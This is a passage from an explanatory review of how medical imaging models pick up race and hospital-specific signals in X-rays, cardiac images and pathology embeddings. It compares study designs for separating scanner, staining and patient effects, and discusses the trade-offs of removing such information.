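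*The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Lotter as finding that acquisition settings such as the view contribute substantially to race recognition. But the view can't be the whole explanation. For a cue with two values, the AUROC is 0.5 plus half the difference in the cue's frequency between the two groups. If 70% of one group's X-rays and 50% of the other's were AP, the view alone would give an AUROC of 0.60. An AUROC of 0.95 would require a difference of 90 percentage points. Several settings combined, such as exposure and image processing, could explain more.

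*Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray* (Burns, Zaiman and colleagues, 2023) investigated whether the information about race lies in the grey levels rather than the anatomy. According to Sutariya and Petersen, Burns and colleagues could identify race from the number of pixels at each grey level alone. Both the body and the machine's settings affect grey levels, so this narrows down what the network uses but doesn't show whether it comes from the patient or the machine.

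Sutariya and Petersen tested whether changing the image could make race harder to recognise. They trained a disease classifier on MIMIC-CXR, a collection from one Boston hospital, then froze it and trained a race classifier on its embeddings. They tested both classifiers on MIMIC-CXR and on another collection, CheXpert.

| Image given to the network | Race AUROC, MIMIC-CXR | Race AUROC, CheXpert | Disease AUROC, CheXpert |
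|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.742 |
| Local contrast evened out | 0.642 | 0.624 | 0.738 |
| Cropped to a box around the lungs | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.738 |
| Everything outside the lungs masked | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.696 |

They conclude that cropping reduces the encoding of race with almost no loss of diagnostic performance. But cropping made no difference on MIMIC-CXR, the dataset on which the race classifier was trained. The classifier's drop in performance on CheXpert could mean that the cues it had learned worked less well on another dataset, rather than that the embeddings contained less information about race. Cropping also removes both technical cues, such as letters at the edge of the image, and parts of the body, such as the shoulders, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

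A network can also appear to recognise race because of other differences between patients. Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, trained networks on heart ultrasound videos to distinguish White patients from others. The AUROC was 0.57 when both groups had the same proportion of men, but about 0.85 when all the White patients were men and all the others women, which was roughly the network's score for recognising sex. The test videos must have had a similar imbalance, because sex would help little in a balanced test. Without any artificial imbalance, a list of the patients' other diseases predicted race with an AUROC of 0.62, about as well as the videos did.

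Chest X-rays may be different, since Gichoya and colleagues found that the patient characteristics they measured explained little of models' ability to recognize race. Acquisition settings probably account for part of that ability, but none of these experiments measures how much.

### Comparing study designs

No single design separates all the causes of a site signature.

| Design | What it can show | What it leaves open |
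|---|---|---|
| One slide scanned on several machines | The scanner's effect on an embedding | Fixation, staining and differences between patients |
| Slices of one tissue block stained by several laboratories | The effect of local staining | Fixation, and small differences between slices |
| Equal numbers of each diagnosis from every hospital | How a tool performs when the site does not predict the diagnosis | Ancestry, age, stage and grade within a diagnosis |
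| Patients matched on recorded characteristics | How much of the signature remains without those differences | Unrecorded differences |
| Several scanners within one hospital | The scanner's effect, if chance decides which patients go to which scanner | Differences between hospitals |
| A probe on background without tissue | Whether the scanner or file processing identifies the hospital | Most effects of staining and fixation |

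Balancing by diagnosis, as PathoROB does, is the most common of these designs in pathology benchmarks. But in the earlier example, tumour grade would still identify the hospital 70% of the time even if both hospitals supplied the same number of tumours. Unbalanced grades would also affect the dominance scores. If A's tumours are mostly high grade and B's mostly low grade, the two groups will lie farther apart in the embeddings, and the scores will count this distance as a hospital effect. Grisi and colleagues acknowledge that their margin can't identify an unlabelled confounder.

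Zhang's study of adversarial adaptors matched patients on race, sex and age by including only White women aged 60 to 79, yet classifiers could still usually identify the hospital from the original embeddings. Those three factors can therefore explain little of the hospital signature, although tumour grade might explain some.

Matching patients on every variable is seldom possible. Three ancestry groups, four age bands, four stages and four tumour subtypes make 192 combinations, and a hospital that contributed 50 patients can cover at most 50 of them. The choice of variables to match on also depends on the question. Matching on receptor status helps isolate the effect of the laboratory, but it would hide one way ancestry might be visible in breast tissue.

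Comparing several scanners within one hospital keeps the staining laboratory and the local population the same. This design works best when two hospitals have the same scanner models. Suppose a number in the embedding averages 0.9 on scanner 1 and 0.7 on scanner 2 at hospital A, and 0.6 and 0.4 on the same models at hospital B. The difference of 0.2 within each hospital comes from the scanners. The difference of 0.3 between hospitals on the same scanner model comes from staining, other preparation or the patients.

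This calculation assumes that the same kinds of patients go to each scanner. X-ray departments seldom meet that condition, because portable machines go to the sickest patients. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 60.5% of the MIMIC-CXR images studied were portable AP X-rays, and many came from emergency and intensive care. Pathology laboratories could meet the condition easily by assigning slides to scanners at random.

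Empty glass contains no information about a patient's tumour, so the slide background can serve as a negative control. A researcher would pass tiles of bare glass through the encoder and train a probe to identify the hospital. If the probe succeeded on new patients' slides, it would have to be detecting the light source, the sensor, compression or something else unrelated to the tissue. The hospital could still have a recognisable stain even if the probe failed. Published tests of this kind on pathology encoders are hard to find.

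The closest example is in heart MRI. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* found that networks could still predict race accurately from images with the heart removed, and less accurately from images cropped tightly around the heart. The networks responded most strongly to areas such as fat under the skin and image artefacts. Fat is part of the patient, while artefacts may come from the scanner, so the image outside the heart can reflect differences between patients as well as technical ones.

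### Whether to remove site information

Howard and colleagues want site signatures controlled mainly because these signatures inflate estimates of a model's accuracy, but fairness is another reason. Women of African ancestry with breast cancer have poorer outcomes, which tumour stage and receptor status don't fully explain, and delayed or inadequate treatment may contribute. If a survival model associates one hospital's stain with poor outcomes, it may give that hospital's future patients worse predictions even if their care improves. It could also give the same tumour a different prognosis if another laboratory stained it. Removing the hospital's signature from the embeddings would prevent both errors.

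The opposing argument is that hospitals' patients really do differ. Suppose again that 60% of A's tumours and 20% of B's are high grade, and that a correction makes the two hospitals' embeddings indistinguishable. Any classifier that uses only those embeddings must then label the same share of tumours high grade at both hospitals. If that share is 40%, the classifier will misclassify at least 20% of the patients at each. No classifier can get the average error rate of the two hospitals below 20%, whatever share it labels high grade. Gentler corrections do less damage, but they can also remove differences in diagnosis, as the earlier centring example showed.

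These positions conflict only when a correction aims to make the hospital impossible to identify. A developer can instead estimate the correction from rescanned slides, so that differences between patients don't contribute to it. This correction could still remove useful information, for example if a scanner changes colour in the same direction as a disease does.

Kim and colleagues measured how much removing information from embeddings reduces classifier performance, although they removed patient characteristics within one hospital, not site. They subtracted the part of each X-ray embedding that a linear formula could predict from a characteristic, then retrained classifiers for ten findings such as fluid around the lungs. Across six encoders, a linear probe distinguished Black from White patients with an average AUROC of 0.83, but removing race lowered the AUROC for the findings by only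 0.0015 on average. Heart failure was harder to recognise, with an AUROC of 0.774, but removing it lowered the AUROC for the findings by 0.018, the largest drop for any of the 24 characteristics. The size of the drop depended mainly on how strongly a characteristic was associated with the finding in the hospital's patients.

Removing race along with related heart conditions also did not narrow the gap in accuracy between racial groups, which averaged 0.069. The removal was only linear, and a nonlinear probe could still predict race afterwards with an AUROC of 0.91, so a more thorough removal might have had a different effect. Still, these results give developers reason to check whether a tool uses a characteristic before removing it, and to measure how the removal affects each group of patients.
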